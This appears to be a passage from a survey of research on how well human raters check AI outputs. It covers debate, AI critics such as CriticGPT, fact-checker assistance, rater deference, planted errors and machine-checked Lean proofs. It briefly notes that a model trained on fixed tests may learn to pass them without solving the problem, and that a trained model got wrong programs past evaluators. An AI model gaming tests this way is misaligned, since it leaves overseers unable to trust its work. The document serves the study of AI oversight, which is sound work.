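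Extra time can also make people surer of a wrong answer. For *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. By the end, they were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more for the right ones.

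Participants who had only GPT-4's answer and the web ended with 74% accuracy, when accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers scored 73% using the web alone. Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In a second wave, they paid a bonus for each correct answer and let participants research for longer, but few did and accuracy hardly changed. They did not randomly assign different time limits, so the study gives only indirect evidence about whether more time helps.

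There is better evidence that practice helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), online workers checked the accuracy of single sentences from Gemini's answers. In the first wave, individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. In a later wave with the same pool of workers, individual ratings were correct 82.7% of the time. Practice therefore seems to have helped at least as much as adding raters, although weaker raters may also have dropped out between waves. The gold labels came from other human raters, whom the researchers considered highly accurate, so some may be wrong.

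### Sources, tools and separate questions

Raters who lack the relevant facts need sources. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, and tested which parts of its output helped raters on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Those who also saw its search results and the quotations it had selected were right 73.3% of the time, while search results without the quotations didn't clearly help. The quotations probably saved raters from having to find the relevant passage. In the study's later wave, when raters had more practice, the quotations no longer clearly helped.

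An obvious way to help raters judge code is to let them run it. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a platform where users try out programs from two models before voting. Two photo gallery programs may look equally plausible as code, even if only one displays the photos properly. The researchers collected 4,731 votes this way, but they had no comparison group that only read the code, so they can't say how much running it improved people's judgments. Most of the AI judges they tested agreed better with the users' votes when the judges could see what the programs did. This suggests that the votes depended on the programs' behaviour, but not that they were more accurate.

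Being able to run a program doesn't guarantee that raters will judge it correctly. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could run tests, yet they accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Running programs also doesn't settle which of two closely matched models is better, because users care about design and readability too. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that for 41% of the model pairs in BigCodeArena, a reliable comparison would take more than 300 votes.

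Asking raters separately whether a text is correct and whether they like it should make them less likely to judge one by the other. Zhuo and colleagues' BigCodeArena lets users vote on correctness, efficiency and appearance as well as overall preference. McAleese and colleagues also used separate questions, but neither study compared them with a single overall question. Separate questions can reveal differences that a single vote would hide, such as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found between feeling understood and getting useful advice. But raters' overall impression can still affect their answers about facts, as it did for the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study.

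### Help from an AI critic

McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on faults in code. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, but more than contractors without it. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own, so the combined reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's.

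The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

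The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critique helped reviewers. Those in the first group saw only answers that the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Some reviewers may also have accepted a complaint they couldn't verify. The result is still useful to developers because it shows that a critic can direct people to answers worth rechecking.

### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges which answer is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The table shows how often human judges chose the correct answer.

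| What judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% |
| One AI adviser | 78% |
| Debate between two AIs | 88% |

Debate's ten-point advantage may not carry over to everyday use, because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and an ordinary assistant is right more often than that. The researchers also selected the judges, keeping 21 of 30 after a trial. But an opponent who can quote the story has a good chance of exposing a convincing lie. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made it less accurate.

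Another way to address the same problem is to train the model to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check, which changes the text itself. Debate instead has an opponent argue against the text as written.

The gains are smaller when debaters have no hidden document to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to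 chance.

Debate clearly changed some people's minds in the right direction, but the result is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The percentages imply that 92 people read the debates and 80 questioned the adviser. The debate readers' final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. The nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance.

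Combining several people's judgments after a debate worked better than having them discuss it. When Carro and colleagues combined votes and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among people who had read debates, 74.0% of final judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all final judgments. A developer could keep the confident judgments and send the rest to a specialist.

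Other recent experiments found no overall gain from showing raters arguments for both sides. Jain and colleagues gave raters two write-ups from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters did no better than raters working alone, and worse than those who saw only the quotations. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people chatted with an AI that answered three out of four questions correctly. Those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who read the arguments did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

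That last result agrees with the earlier experiments by Si and colleagues and Palod and colleagues, so showing both sides is most useful when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. The verified quotations probably explain much of the strong result in Khan and colleagues' experiment, because they gave judges facts they could trust without trusting either debater.

### When raters defer to the assistant

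An assistant can make raters less accurate when it is wrong, which is when a developer needs them. On sentences that Jain and colleagues' fact-checker judged correctly, raters were right 71.3% of the time alone, 79.3% when they saw its quotations, and 86% when they also saw its reasoning and verdict. On sentences it judged wrongly, the quotations did not lower accuracy (64.0%, against 61.5% alone), but the reasoning and verdict made raters significantly less accurate than they were alone. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Once raters had more practice, showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their overall accuracy.

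Jain and colleagues suggest letting the AI fact-checker decide when it is confident and sending the remaining cases to people. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When a majority vote of unaided raters replaced its verdict on the 280 least certain sentences, accuracy rose to 89.3%. With raters who had the quotations, it rose to 91.3%. Practice may account for part of the extra gain, because the raters with quotations worked later, and practised unaided raters eventually brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The method also can't correct mistakes the AI makes with confidence, because raters never see those sentences.

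Developers can measure how much raters defer to an AI assistant by planting errors in its advice. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and comments. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the changes. They discarded planted errors that a rater couldn't have checked from the video, which left 26.

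The experts agreed less with the altered scores than with the sound ones, with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 would be guessing. This is fairly good, but the test was easier than real work because the planted errors were large and the researchers compared them only with AI scores within a point of the correct one. Smaller natural errors would be harder to notice.

A shared AI assistant can also make raters agree without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is very little evidence, and the new scores may be better. But if the critique had missed a serious flaw, all four could have missed it too.

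Feedback may not quickly stop people from deferring to an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classed as more or less sensitive to a drug. The physicians saw results showing that both groups responded equally well, yet they struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

Some experts ask another AI to do the checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. One confirmed a criticism of a paper's code by asking Claude Code. Another thought a criticism was right but hadn't read all the code. A developer who counted these as independent human checks would overestimate how much checking took place.

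*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways a human check can fail. The check itself may let a false claim through, or the person may carry it out wrongly. If the first happens at most 10% of the time and the second at most 15%, a false claim survives at most 25% of the time. A better assistant can suggest checks that let fewer false claims through, but a tired or trusting rater can still make more mistakes in carrying them out.

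### Tests and later outcomes

Developers can sometimes check whether an output is correct without asking people. For code, running a large set of tests is usually more reliable than asking a reader. But tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. The test sets in Wen and colleagues' study had 34 tests on average. That many random tests would have only about a 3% chance (1 − 0.999³⁴) of exposing a bug that affects one input in 1,000. A model trained on a fixed set of tests may also learn to pass them without solving the problem.

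Raters don't have to predict a text's results if they can see what happened later, as with the research proposals in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study and the simulated purchases in Liang and colleagues'. But outcomes take time and depend on things the model doesn't control, so developers need many outcomes or a randomised comparison to tell quality from luck.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the language Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

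Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs step by step. Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) explains that a small trusted core, the kernel, does the checking, so nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. An AI can produce thousands of lines that no person would want to read, but if one step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it looks. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this spares mathematicians from repeatedly checking the same results by hand.

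About 45% of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers from October 2026, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Specialists can concentrate on what the code proves in those papers, but they still have to look for wrong signs and missing cases line by line in the other 400 or so.

A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the code's definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The statement then has a one-line proof, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because anything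 can be proved from them.

Checking a theorem's statement and definitions usually takes much less reading than checking its proof, but the rater must know the subject. A model may also have written the statement and definitions, so raters could still accept a plausible error in them. Verified software has the same weakness, since a program can meet its specification and still not do what its users need. For most essays and personal advice, nobody can write a specification that captures what makes the answer good.

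### Which remedy for which fault

| Fault | Remedy with the best evidence | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Developers don't know how many errors raters miss | Planted errors like the current model's, mixed with correct answers | The arithmetic is sound, but matching natural errors is hard |
| Single ratings vary by chance | A majority vote of independent raters | Good: 75.1% to 80.6% in Jain and colleagues' study |
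| Raters are new to the task | Practice | Moderate: 75.1% to 82.7%, but some raters may have dropped out |
| Raters lack the relevant facts | Selected quotations from sources | Moderate: a four-point gain that disappeared with practice |
| Raters can't read the source document | Debate with verified quotations | Good in Khan and colleagues' experiment, weaker where debaters had no document to quote |
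| Raters overlook faults in an answer | An AI critic, with a person checking its complaints | Good for code, but the critic invents some faults |
| Raters defer to an assistant | Showing its evidence and withholding its verdict | Moderate: one large study |
| Raters confuse liking with correctness | Separate questions | Weak: no direct comparison with a single question |
| Code looks right but doesn't work | A large set of tests | Strong for common inputs, weak for rare ones |
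| A plan sounds better than it is | Outcomes observed later | Good, but slow and affected by luck |
| A long proof hides a wrong step | A machine-checked proof, with a specialist reading the statement | Very strong for the proof, but the statement still depends on human judgment |
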